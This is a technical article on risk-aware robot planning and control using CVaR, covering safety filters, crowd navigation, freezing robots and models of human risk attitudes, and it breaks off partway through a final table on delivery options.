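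### How much clearance does each functional add?

Suppose that the error in the pedestrian's predicted distance is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Each risk limit then amounts to a fixed extra clearance. At α = 0.05:

| Limit | Standard deviations | Added clearance | Chance of a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint (VaR) | 1.64 | 0.49 m | 5% |
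| CVaR | 2.06 | 0.62 m | 2% |
| EVaR | 2.45 | 0.73 m | 0.7% |

The multiple for CVaR is the height of the standard bell curve at 1.64, divided by α. For EVaR it is the square root of 2 ln(1/α).

When the error is Gaussian and the loss is a distance, a CVaR limit at 5% is equivalent to a chance constraint at about 2%, so switching to CVaR only makes the chance constraint stricter.

The chance constraint and the CVaR limit differ when the tail is heavy. Suppose the pedestrian ends up 0.2 m closer than predicted in 96% of cases and 2 m closer in the other 4%. At α = 0.05, the chance constraint adds a margin of 0.2 m, which does not account for the larger error. CVaR adds (0.04 × 2 + 0.01 × 0.2)/0.05 = 1.64 m. A stricter chance constraint cannot produce this intermediate margin, because its margin jumps from 0.2 m to 2 m once α falls below 0.04.

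### Model predictive control with CVaR constraints

Model predictive control (MPC) treats each cycle as an optimisation problem. It minimises a cost, such as distance from the desired path, over a short horizon, subject to the robot's dynamics, the limits of its motors and a set of safety constraints. To require that the CVaR of the losses L₁ to L_N is at most zero, the designer adds a threshold s and one extra variable e_j per sample:

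s + (e₁ + … + e_N)/(αN) ≤ 0, with e_j ≥ L_j − s and e_j ≥ 0

If the losses depend linearly on the commands, so do the CVaR constraints, and standard solvers can handle them quickly. Akella and colleagues contrast this with a chance constraint on samples from a non-Gaussian distribution, which is much slower to solve because it needs yes-or-no variables to select which samples may fail. Since CVaR is never below VaR, meeting the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) uses CVaR near pedestrians and cyclists for this reason.

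Avoiding an obstacle is a nonlinear problem because the robot can pass on either side. Controllers approximate the problem around an initial guess, solve the approximation, and repeat from the new solution. A poor initial guess can commit the robot to the worse side.

*STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied MPC with CVaR to wheeled and four-legged robots underground. The program builds a grid map from laser scans and estimates a mean and a variance for several hazards in each cell, including collisions, steep slopes, slippery ground and hidden drops. It combines the hazards into a single cost per cell and computes the CVaR of that cost. A search over the map finds a long path with low total risk. MPC then follows that path over a shorter horizon, treating any cell above a maximum risk as an obstacle. Each MPC cycle starts with a library of candidate plans, including the previous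 plan, several turns and a braking manoeuvre, to avoid poor initial guesses.

An early version, described in *STEP* (2021), guided a Spot robot through 420 m of a lava tube in 24 minutes, covering 1,205 square metres of rough ground. A wheeled Husky robot explored two levels of an abandoned subway of about 200 by 100 m. The terrain and planning software typically used about one processor core. The later version ran in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government competition for underground robots. Dixit and colleagues report that it planned safe paths there through six difficult sections of tunnel, building and cave.

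The paper gives no collision counts for these trials and no success rates for a rival controller in the same places. For comparison, it reports only that an earlier planner, which ignored uncertainty, kept changing its plan as sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear. In 50 simulations on random maps, the robot took short paths at α = 0.95 and long, safer detours at α = 0.05.

The field trials also provide little evidence about CVaR in particular, because Dixit and colleagues assume that every hazard is Gaussian. Under that assumption, the CVaR of a cell at α = 0.05 is its mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, and a planner that used this sum directly would behave identically. The trials support the more basic idea of avoiding ground that the robot has not seen well.

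The path search uses nested CVaR, which under these assumptions is the sum of the cells' CVaRs. Over 100 equally uncertain cells, it adds 100 times as much for risk as it would for one cell. If the errors were independent, static CVaR would add only ten times as much as for one cell, because the standard deviation of the total cost would grow only tenfold. In practice the difference between the two is smaller, because an error in the robot's estimated position affects many cells at once.

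### Penalising risky rollouts

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) replaces the solver with random sampling. It adds random changes to the previous plan to produce perhaps a thousand sequences of commands, then simulates the trajectory, or rollout, each would produce and computes its cost S. The new plan is a weighted average of the sequences, with weights roughly proportional to exp(−S/τ), where τ controls how strongly the average favours low-cost rollouts.

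To make MPPI risk-averse, the designer adds a penalty to S for every step at which the CVaR of the clearance loss exceeds a limit. *DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) used a penalty of 100 per metre over the limit and τ = 2 for a simulated ground vehicle. A rollout that exceeds the limit by 0.1 m at one step receives a penalty of 10, which divides its weight by e⁵, or about 150.

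A graphics processor can simulate the rollouts in parallel. Each update of Beklaryan and colleagues' controller involved 1,200 rollouts, 20 steps and 10 sampled positions, or 240,000 distances per obstacle. It took about 19 milliseconds on a powerful workstation, which was fast enough for a vehicle that needed a command every 40 milliseconds, though with only ten samples. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) warns that the sampling needed for CVaR may be too slow for real time.

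MPPI also suits harms that vary in severity. In *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds*, Dong, Papalia and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict how badly a rock would deform an off-road vehicle's tyres from each angle of approach. The network assigns a probability to each of several levels of damage, without assuming a bell curve. The planner then adds the CVaR of the damage to each rollout's cost. The vehicle crossed a simulated 40 m boulder field in 91% of attempts, compared with 73% for a baseline. The comparison was between damage models, so it shows the value of predicting damage by angle but does not isolate the effect of CVaR.

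Because the risk penalty is not a hard limit, MPPI still returns a weighted average of the rollouts when all of them are dangerous. It therefore always produces a command, but the command may be unsafe.

### Guarding against a wrong predictor

All these calculations trust the predictor's samples. A distributionally robust controller instead plans for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set around the predicted one. Beklaryan and colleagues define the set by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. If the average may be as large as ε, the worst distribution spends all of it on the most dangerous fraction α of cases and moves each of them ε/α closer to the robot. Moving an obstacle by one metre changes the clearance by at most one metre, so

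worst-case CVaR ≤ CVaR + ε/α

For self-driving vehicles, *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) derives the same correction from a robust chance constraint. The correction grows quickly as α shrinks, so an average error of 2 cm adds 0.4 m of clearance at α = 0.05 and 2 m at α = 0.01.

Because the correction is a constant, it takes almost no time to compute. Beklaryan and colleagues tested it in a roundabout where the predictions were up to 0.4 seconds out of date. They set ε to 0.094 m, which gives a margin of 1.88 m for a vehicle 0.8 m long. The table shows the results of 100 simulated runs per controller. RA-MPPI is an earlier method that uses CVaR, and DRA-MPPI estimates collision probabilities. A negative clearance means the vehicles overlapped.

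| Controller | Added margin | Runs with a collision | Mean closest clearance | Mean cost of successful runs | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | none | 100 | −0.16 m | – | 19 ms |
| DRA-MPPI | none | 24 | 0.08 m | 6.07 | 65 ms |
| RA-MPPI | none | 52 | −0.03 m | 6.66 | 19 ms |
| RA-MPPI | 1.88 m | 0 | 1.98 m | 9.95 | 19 ms |
| DR2-MPPI | none | 67 | −0.05 m | 6.81 | 19 ms |
| DR2-MPPI | 1.88 m | 0 | 0.77 m | 7.29 | 19 ms |

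CVaR alone did not keep the vehicle safe. The sampled positions had a standard deviation of 0.07 m, so taking the worst of ten samples added only about 0.11 m of clearance, while the correction added 1.88 m. RA-MPPI with the same fixed margin also avoided every collision, so an engineer could have matched the result by choosing 1.88 m directly, although the robust theory gives a reason for that margin.

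DR2-MPPI finished with a lower cost than RA-MPPI at the same margin, but it also let other vehicles come much closer, to 0.77 m on average, well inside the margin it was supposed to keep. Its lower cost may therefore come partly from a weaker penalty for breaking the margin. The margin raised DR2-MPPI's mean cost by 7%, but the mean without the margin covers only the 33 runs that ended safely, so it is hard to tell from the table how much the margin adds to the cost.

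In simulations of small Crazyflie drones, the correction reduced DR2-MPPI's collisions from 37 runs in 100 to one and raised the mean cost by 22%. Beklaryan and colleagues then flew two real drones in opposite directions around a figure of eight, five times per controller. DR2-MPPI had no collisions with a margin of 0.17 m and three without the margin, while MPPI and the ten-sample version of RA-MPPI collided in four runs each. The average closest gap was 7.7 cm. The researchers chose ε by trial in the simulations, not from measured prediction errors, and they do not claim a safety guarantee.

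Other designs calibrate the margin from data. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* computes sets of likely obstacle positions before the vehicle sets off. With a deliberately faulty predictor, its controller violated the obstacle constraint less often than one that averaged over samples, and it took 49.9 milliseconds per solution instead of 104.9. *Risk-Aware Planning and Control in Extreme Environments* (Dixit, 2023) adjusts the error range while the robot is running, based on how accurate recent predictions were. Both approaches learn from past errors, which may not include those that arise when a pedestrian reacts to the robot.

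### Filtering a proposed command

A safety filter leaves planning to another controller and changes that controller's commands only when necessary. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set. For a vehicle that must stay 3 m from a pedestrian, h can be the distance minus 3 m. The filter keeps h from shrinking faster than κh, where κ is a chosen rate. With κ = 1 per second and the pedestrian 5 m away, h is 2 m, so the vehicle may approach at up to 2 m per second. At 3.5 m, the limit is 0.5 m per second.

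When the distance is uncertain, so is the violation, which is the approach speed minus κh. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over commands u, subject to CVaR_α(violation) ≤ 0

The filter returns the safe command closest to the proposed one, so a proposal that is already safe passes through unchanged. With the Gaussian error of 0.3 m and α = 0.05, the speed limit at 5 m falls from 2 to 1.38 m per second. The filter works with any planner, including a learned policy, but it checks only one step ahead, so it can't detect that a series of permitted commands leads to a state with no safe command.

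Akella and colleagues describe such a filter for Cassie, a two-legged robot whose steps differ unpredictably from those of the simple model used to plan them. In simulation, the robot left the safe region with no filter and with a filter that used averages, but stayed inside with one that used CVaR. It also stayed within the boundaries when it walked in a laboratory. The designers obtained the range of model errors from simulations but assumed that every error in that range was equally likely, so the tail of the distribution is also an assumption.

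Running a CVaR filter at every step takes time, so *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) uses a simple filter most of the time and switches to CVaR when the safety margin runs low. A step is good if the barrier condition holds with at least 1 unit to spare and bad otherwise. The risk budget allows one bad step in any five. The four good steps each leave at least 1 unit to spare, slightly discounted over time, so the bad step can miss the condition by up to 3.8 units without taking the vehicle from a safe state to an unsafe one by the end of the five.

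Their "feasibility" version switches only when the budget is used up and the simple filter's solver finds no solution. The "quality" version switches as soon as the budget is used up. The table gives the results of 300 simulated runs per method, with the pedestrians' positions uncertain by up to 5 m in each direction. A run succeeds if the vehicle stays more than 2.8 m from every pedestrian.

| Filter | Success | Mean closest distance | Mean computing time | Mean distance from path |
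|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ignores uncertainty | 67% | 6.3 m | 22.4 ms | 3.9 m |
| CVaR at every step | 98% | 11.3 m | 56.2 ms | 4.2 m |
| Switching, feasibility | 94% | 7.1 m | 24.2 ms | 3.2 m |
| Switching, quality | 96% | 8.3 m | 25.7 ms | 3.6 m |

Switching kept the vehicle closer to its path and more than halved the average computing time, but it also failed more often. The feasibility version came too close to a pedestrian in about 18 runs, compared with about 6 for CVaR at every step. In a related test, the vehicle used the CVaR filter in only 1% to 3% of steps, so the average computing time barely reflects how long those steps take. If they take about 56 milliseconds, they miss the 50-millisecond deadline for even 20 updates a second, and they occur when the vehicle is in most danger.

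As printed, the filter's equations require every sampled combination of vehicle and pedestrian positions to meet the same limit as the CVaR. If every sample meets that limit, the CVaR, which is the average of the worst 5%, must meet it too. The CVaR constraint therefore has no effect, and the filter guards against the worst sample instead.

### When no safe command exists

Sometimes no command meets the risk limit, for example when a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van. In Chang and colleagues' simulations, the solver reported no solution in 12% to 18% of steps, even in successful runs. A command that met the limit may have existed in many of these steps, because a solver that must update 20 to 50 times a second often gives the same message when it runs out of time.

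Designers commonly add a slack variable so that the problem almost always has a solution. It lets the controller exceed the limit by some amount, with a steep penalty for doing so. However, a CVaR limit with slack no longer guarantees anything unless the slack is capped. Chang and colleagues cap it, so the problem may again have no solution.

Dixit and colleagues use slack and several other fallbacks. If the optimiser fails, the robot takes the collision-free trajectory in its library with the lowest objective value. If every trajectory collides, it brakes as hard as it can to reduce the energy of the impact. If it remains trapped in a dangerous area, it gradually raises α or its maximum permitted risk until it finds a way out. Separate routines reverse the robot along its path if it tilts too far and wriggle it free if its wheels get stuck.

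Raising α is sensible for a robot alone in a cave, since the alternative is losing the robot. Near people, the same rule would make the robot take more risk just when it has no safe options left, and the person at risk would have no say in that decision. Braking is a better default for a slow robot on a pavement, but it does not help a drone in flight.

Akella and colleagues describe MPC schemes that tighten the constraints on later steps so that, with a stated probability, a controller that has a solution now will also have one in the next cycle. This guarantee holds only if the model of the uncertainty is correct.

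### Safe at every step, but not over the whole trip

Most of these controllers limit the risk separately at each step, which can miss a danger spread over several steps. Suppose a controller samples 20 futures over 20 steps, with α = 0.1. At each step, a different future has the robot overlapping the pedestrian by 0.1 m, and in the next-worst future the robot clears the pedestrian by 0.2 m. The CVaR is −0.05 m at every step, so the plan meets every limit even though all 20 futures contain a collision.

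The controller can avoid this by taking the largest loss in each future before computing the CVaR. Every future then has a loss of 0.1 m, so the CVaR is 0.1 m and the controller rejects the plan. Akella and colleagues cite one obstacle-avoidance method that works this way. The theorem they present for risk-aware barrier functions limits the risk at each moment rather than the risk of the largest loss.

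Even a limit on the whole plan covers only its horizon, which was 0.8 seconds for Beklaryan and colleagues' vehicle, and each new cycle allows the same risk again. Suppose the delivery robot spends 100 cycles exactly at its CVaR limit, with a 2% chance of breaching the clearance in each cycle. The chance of at least one breach is 87% if the errors are independent and 2% if the same error persists throughout. The true figure depends on how errors in successive cycles are related, which a limit on each step does not account for. The robot can also correct its course after each measurement, so its actual risk may be lower than the risk calculated for its plans.

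A designer can limit the risk over the whole encounter, without knowing how the errors are related, by dividing the allowed probability of a breach among the cycles. Keeping the total chance below 1% over 100 cycles means allowing each cycle 0.01%. With the Gaussian error of 0.3 m, this raises the added clearance from 0.49 m to 1.12 m, which may leave the robot no way past the pedestrian on a narrow pavement.

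## What changes when the uncertainty comes from people?

The controllers described so far usually predict where a pedestrian might go and then test every candidate plan against the same predictions. That is reasonable for wind or loose ground, which do not react to the robot's plans, but pedestrians speed up, step aside or stop depending on what the robot does. Each plan therefore has its own distribution of pedestrian movements and its own cost distribution. An MDP can represent this because its probabilities may depend on the action, but those probabilities are hard to estimate.

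### Data from one policy mislead about another

Suppose the delivery robot meets a pedestrian at a gap wide enough for only one of them. Waiting carries a penalty of 10. Going carries no penalty if the pedestrian gives way and a penalty of 50 if not, because the robot then has to brake hard within an arm's length of the pedestrian. For the past month the robot has always waited, and in 98% of these meetings the pedestrian walked straight on. If the robot predicts the outcome of going from those records, the CVaR of going at α = 0.05 is 50, so it keeps waiting. But the pedestrians walked on because the robot had stopped. If only 0.5% of them would refuse to give way to a moving robot, the true CVaR of going is 0.005 × 50 / 0.05 = 5, so going is better than waiting.

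This error can last indefinitely, since a robot that always waits collects no evidence about what happens when it goes. The opposite error is more dangerous. People may give way to an unfamiliar machine and stop doing so once they learn that it brakes for them. If 2% refuse to give way, the CVaR of going is 20, and a robot that relies on its old records will go when it should wait. Going and waiting have the same CVaR at a refusal rate of 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an engineer would need about 300 meetings in which the robot went and nobody refused, and each meeting would expose a pedestrian to the risk being measured.

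In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) measured how badly a cautious policy can transfer from one crowd to another. They trained the policy in simulation, adjusting the penalty for unsafe behaviour according to the CVaR of each trip's safety cost at α = 0.05. They then tested it in a 12 m square with 20 people and compared it with GenSafeNav, an earlier method that does not use CVaR.

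| Crowd | Collisions, CVaR-based policy | Collisions, GenSafeNav |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Streams of people crossing the route | 21.4% | 26.8% |
| Streams merging on the route | 13.3% | 19.9% |
| Most people speed up during the trip | 24.3% | 30.1% |

Changing the crowd multiplied the collision rate by between 6 and 11, a far larger effect than the difference between the two methods. Some collisions may have been unavoidable, because people in the crossing streams walked at about 1.8 m/s and the robot's top speed was about 1 m/s. The policy also relied on regions around each predicted position that should have contained the person 90% of the time. In the crossing crowd, they did so about 80% of the time, even though the method keeps adjusting them to recent errors. The researchers changed the crowd themselves in this test, but when people react to the robot,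 each new policy can also change how the crowd behaves.

### Why cautious robots freeze

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem. When a busy crowd exceeds a certain level of complexity, a cautious planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive manoeuvres.

One cause of freezing is that uncertainty about a pedestrian's position grows with time. If the standard deviation of the predicted position grows by 0.3 m per second, the extra clearance that CVaR requires at α = 0.05 is 0.62 m after one second and 2.5 m after four. The robot has to keep that distance on either side of the pedestrian, and few pavements are wide enough. A smaller α makes the robot freeze sooner.

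Trautman and Patel point out in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that even a robot that knew everyone's future path exactly might find no way through a dense crowd. People open a gap as someone approaches, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot count on a gap that does not exist yet.

Their remedy is joint prediction, which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd:

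1. Predict a range of paths for each person from their movements so far and their likely destinations, and do the same for the robot.
2. Combine these into joint futures, with one path for each person and one for the robot. Reduce the probability of any joint future in which two of them come too close at the same moment.
3. Find the most probable joint future.
4. Move the robot one step along its own path in that future, observe the crowd again and repeat.

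In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 m through the diners. People barely noticed the robot at first, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They completed 488 runs over about three months. According to figures that Trautman and Patel reproduce, the joint method was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, compared with 63% of 126 runs for a planner that ignored cooperation.

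The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), summarises this as a ratio of more than three to one. But more of the joint method's runs were in sparse crowds. Reweighting its results to match the other planner's crowd densities raises its unsafe rate to about 32% and lowers the ratio to two to one. That is still a large improvement, although an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the diners. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners consistently failed.

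### The danger of assuming that people will yield

A simpler way to unfreeze a robot is to predict that everyone will move out of its way. Trautman and Patel reject this because it in effect assumes that the robot controls the crowd, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Under joint prediction, the robot and the people around it share the work of avoiding each other.

It has a related weakness, however, because it follows the most probable future and ignores the tail. In the narrow-gap example, a robot that goes because the pedestrian will probably give way would go whether 0.5% or 20% of pedestrians refuse. A risk-averse planner could instead sample many joint futures for each plan and compare the plans' CVaRs. That would distinguish the two cases, but only if the model included a realistic share of people who don't cooperate.

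Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about that share in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. They had 80 people work in pairs, building block towers in a 3.5 m square while a robot drove between the workstations. Half the participants were in Michigan with a slim 25 kg robot, and half were in Toulouse with a 227 kg one. The researchers scored how much the people and the robot each changed course to avoid a collision. A score of zero means no effort to avoid it, and a negative score means moving towards it.

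| Site | Robot's effort | People's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites, people did less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them, and in Michigan they did nothing on average. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, but the sites differed in other ways too.

They also compared five ways of predicting people's movements. One of them, CoHAN, assumes that people and robots share the work of avoidance equally. In Michigan, its predictions were off by 1.51 m on average, compared with 1.15 m for the assumption that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. In Toulouse, where people cooperated slightly more, the two were about equally accurate. Neither CoHAN nor a neural network that also modelled interaction brought a clear gain in the team's productivity. With either one, the team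 was less productive than with a robot that ignored people, although that robot caused more discomfort than the one using the neural network. All the robots moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, and ignoring people would be much harder to defend at walking speed.

A planner could try to learn during an encounter whether the person ahead is cooperating. Han and Zhu did this for moving obstacles by weighting several simple motion models, including yielding and aggressive ones, and updating the weights from recent movements. In their bottleneck simulations, the updates did not change the success rate. They gave the robot slightly more clearance but increased planning time from 429 to 536 milliseconds. Sun, Trautman and Murphey argue in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) that misjudging people is a broader cause of poor navigation than crowding, because robots can also perform badly near people in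 sparse crowds.

### Collisions and delay at different risk levels

*Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) compares risk levels. In each of 120 simulated runs, a safety filter had to bring a robot past five moving obstacles. At α = 0.01, the robot never collided, but it succeeded in only one run. In the other 119, the filter reached a point where no command met the limit, which is the freezing robot problem. At α = 0.99, which is close to using the average, the robot succeeded in 69 runs and collided in 13, and in the other 38 the filter reached a point where no command met the limit.

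The paper proposes choosing the smallest α that leaves at least one permitted command, up to a ceiling, and keeping a greater distance from approaching obstacles. This version succeeded in 110 runs and collided in 7. Its successful trips took 13.1 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 at α = 0.99. The greater distance may account for part of the improvement, so the result does not isolate the effect of adjusting α. Near people, the rule has the same drawback as Dixit and colleagues' fallback of raising α when a robot is trapped.

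In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose the risk level and an extra safety margin for each nearby obstacle. They tested five versions, each in 500 simulated runs with 20 obstacles.

| Version | Collisions | Mean time of successful trips |
|---|---|---|
| No CVaR filter | 19.6% | 6.4 s |
| Fixed risk level, fixed margin | 14.4% | 12.8 s |
| Learned risk level, fixed margin | 14.0% | 13.0 s |
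| Fixed risk level, learned margin | 7.6% | 13.0 s |
| Learned risk level, learned margin | 2.6% | 14.4 s |

The learned margin made a larger difference than the learned risk level. Learning only the risk level, with the margin fixed, had almost no effect on collisions, but learning both cut them by about two thirds. The effect on trip time is uncertain. These figures suggest that the full method more than doubles it, but in another comparison Wang and colleagues report 6.9 seconds for the same method, with the same collision rate and number of obstacles, and do not explain the difference.

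The robot in *DiffCVaR* also received the true probabilities of the obstacles' movements from the simulator, which a robot on a real pavement would not have. The obstacles in both studies did not react to the robot, so the experiments show how α trades collisions against delay only in a crowd that never reacts. They probably exaggerate freezing, since real people sometimes make room, and they cannot show whether people would take advantage of a cautious robot.

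### When caution causes harm

A robot that hesitates can attract people. In a profile published by Caltech, Trautman recalls that passers-by generally ignored a robot that moved with purpose. Once it paused, people began to harass it, and a crowd could gather and leave it unable to move. A planner that treats stopping as risk-free does not account for this danger.

When an automated car brakes hard, the person at risk may be in the car behind. Suppose two cars travel at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 m, and the automated car in front brakes at 6 m/s² because it has detected a possible pedestrian. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at nearly 8 m/s. If the front car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind has time to stop.

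Whether hard braking counts as cautious depends on which harms the cost includes. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a pedestrian is about to step out, and that hitting them would cost 1,000. Hard braking prevents this but has a 5% chance of causing a rear collision that costs 50. If the cost leaves out the rear collision, braking appears to carry no risk. With both harms included, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 50 for braking and 20 for driving on, so a risk-averse car drives on. At α = 0.01, the CVaR is still 50 for braking but 100 for driving on, so the car brakes. A smaller α gives more weight to the rarer, more severe harm, which here protects the pedestrian but exposes the people in both cars to a greater risk of a rear collision.

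None of the crowd simulations above includes a vehicle following the robot. They count a sudden stop as a delay at most, so they cannot reveal this kind of harm.

### How people weigh small chances

To predict people's reactions, a robot also needs some idea of how they deal with risk themselves. Economists and psychologists often use cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It replaces the probability p of a loss with a weight

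w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ = 0.69, the standard value for losses, a 1% chance has a weight of about 4% and a 5% chance about 11%. Large probabilities shrink; a 95% chance, for example, has a weight of about 85%. The theory also transforms the outcomes, usually so that a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

When there are several possible losses, the theory applies w to the chance of a loss at least as large as each one. In the earlier choice between passing a pedestrian fast and giving way, the collision has a weight of 4.0% instead of 1%, and the near miss has a weight of 7.2% instead of 4%. The weighted cost is 5.2 for passing fast and 3.3 for giving way. Somebody who weights probabilities like this gives way, even without transforming the costs, while a risk-neutral robot passes fast.

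In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a prospect theory model of their human partners and compared it with the "noisily rational" model common in robotics, in which people usually choose the option with the best average outcome but sometimes make random errors. They first asked 30 people online to imagine driving towards a yellow light, with a $500 fine for running a red light and a different fine for arriving late. Most people chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. Prospect theory predicted these choices much better than the noisily rational model. When the chance was 95% and stopping was best on average, the two models did equally well.

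In a second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, and an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. In the laboratory, ten participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational model predicted that they would build the unstable one, so the robot using it often reached for the cup they wanted. When the robot used a prospect theory model instead, it got in the way less and the pairs finished sooner.

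The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, only one more than the stable tower, so it took very little caution to prefer the stable one. When the averages were far apart in the driving task, people chose the better option 93% of the time. Prospect theory also has more adjustable parameters, and in the online cup-stacking study Kwon and colleagues tested both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. The shorter completion times are therefore stronger evidence than the closer fit, though they come from only ten people.

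Researchers have since added perceived risk to models of pedestrians. *Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments* (2025) reports that a model of this kind predicted pedestrians' paths more accurately than two standard models. The model's simulated pedestrians also avoided every collision in the test scenarios. Some real pedestrians are worse at avoiding cars, so a car tested only against the simulated ones could seem safer than it is.

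### Inferring a person's attitude to risk

Prospect theory fixes the form of a person's attitude in advance. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is more flexible. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works out from someone's behaviour what costs they are trying to minimise, and usually assumes that they care about the average. The risk-sensitive version assumes that they minimise some coherent risk functional, which means planning for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. It then infers the set:

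1. List the possible outcomes and the cost of each action in each outcome.
2. Start with an ambiguity set that contains every probability distribution over those outcomes.
3. Observe a choice. If the person took a risky action when a safer one was available, remove the distributions that would have made the risky action look too costly.
4. Repeat with further choices until the set is small enough to predict new ones.

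Suppose a driver knows there is a 10% chance a pedestrian will step out, and that passing leads to a loss of 100 if this happens and 0 otherwise. The driver takes a detour with a loss of 20 rather than pass, but would rather pass than take a detour with a loss of 40. The highest probability of stepping out in the driver's ambiguity set must therefore be between 20% and 40%. If the driver minimises CVaR, α is between 0.25 and 0.5. Observing more of the driver's choices would narrow the range.

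Singh, Lacotte and colleagues developed this approach in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2018) and tested it in a driving game with ten people. Each player had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The method reproduced driving styles ranging from nearly risk-neutral to very cautious. It also predicted the players' driving better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible. But nobody could get hurt in the game, so the players may have treated risk differently than they would on a road.

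A deeper problem is that choices alone may not reveal why somebody is being careful. Suppose that a person gives way in the fast-or-slow example. At least three explanations fit:

- *Caution.* The person minimises CVaR, with α below one half.
- *A different goal.* The person minimises the average cost but considers a collision to be worse than 200, where the designer put it at 100.
- *A mistaken belief.* The person minimises the average cost but thinks the chance of a collision is above 2%, when it is really 1%.

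A researcher can separate some of these explanations by changing the probabilities. If the chance of a collision falls to 0.4%, a person who minimises CVaR at α = 0.05 still gives way, but one who minimises the average loss and assigns a collision a loss of 250 now goes fast. So does a person who minimises the average loss, assigns a collision a loss of 100 and overestimates its probability by a factor of 2.5. Choices like these cannot distinguish the last two people, because the average depends on the probability multiplied by the loss. The researcher has to ask them what they believe, or tell them the true probability and see whether they change their minds.

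Gagne and Dayan found a similar confusion in real data. They reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a 200-round task where the chances of winning drifted over time. A model with CVaR described about 40% of the participants better than a risk-neutral one, and many of these people were very cautious, with α below 0.2. Under the risk-neutral model, their caution had looked like a habit of repeating earlier choices, or like slow learning. When they simulated a cautious agent with no such habit and fitted the risk-neutral model to its choices, the fit wrongly indicated that the agent had the habit.

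### Should a robot copy human caution or correct it?

A robot should treat predicting people's decisions and making its own as separate problems. If it has to predict whether a driver will stop at a yellow light, it should use the driver's actual attitude to risk, including any errors. Kwon and colleagues emphasise that this is different from making the robot itself risk-averse. Their robot arm finished sooner because it accounted for its partner's caution.

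Majumdar and Pavone want the robot's own decisions to use a functional that satisfies their axioms, and prospect theory gives one good reason to agree. Suppose a robot can accept a sure cost of 90 or take a 95% chance of a cost of 100. The gamble's average cost is 95, and every functional that satisfies the axioms assigns it a risk of at least 95, so the robot accepts the 90. Prospect theory's weights give the gamble a score of only about 85, so a robot that copied people would gamble. People often take risks to escape a nearly certain loss, and a robot that copied this habit would take chances with the people in its way when it was running late.

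Still, designers should not override every attitude that departs from the axioms. If a passenger is careful because an injury would be worse for them than the designer assumed, the designer should correct the cost function. If the passenger overestimates the chance of an injury, giving them accurate information is better than permanently slowing the car. Even then, fear is unpleasant, so a close pass that alarms somebody does some harm even if it is safe. Behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish these cases, so a robot that infers α from how people drive may copy their mistakes along with their values. A driver's choices are also weak evidence of how much risk pedestrians would accept.

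### When the robot does not know what people want

A robot may be unsure of its objective. A person's past behaviour usually fits several goals, and a robot that picks one of them may pursue the wrong one. To hedge against this, Brown, Niekum and Petrik's *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) uses demonstrations to infer a set of plausible reward functions, with a probability for each. It then chooses the policy with the best weighted combination of average performance and CVaR across those reward functions. Javed, Brown and colleagues extended the method to larger problems with continuous states in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021).

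Here the tail consists of goals the person might have. For each goal, the method still averages over possible outcomes, so it does not by itself guard against rare accidents.

Suppose the delivery robot arrives with a parcel and nobody is home. Based on earlier deliveries, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 that the recipient cares mostly about speed, 0.3 that they care mostly about theft, and 0.1 that they care mostly about privacy. The table gives the cost of each option for each kind of recipient.

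| Option | Speed (0.6) | Theft (0.3) | Privacy (0.1) | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at the door | 0 | 20 | 5 | 6.5 | 20 | 16.25 |
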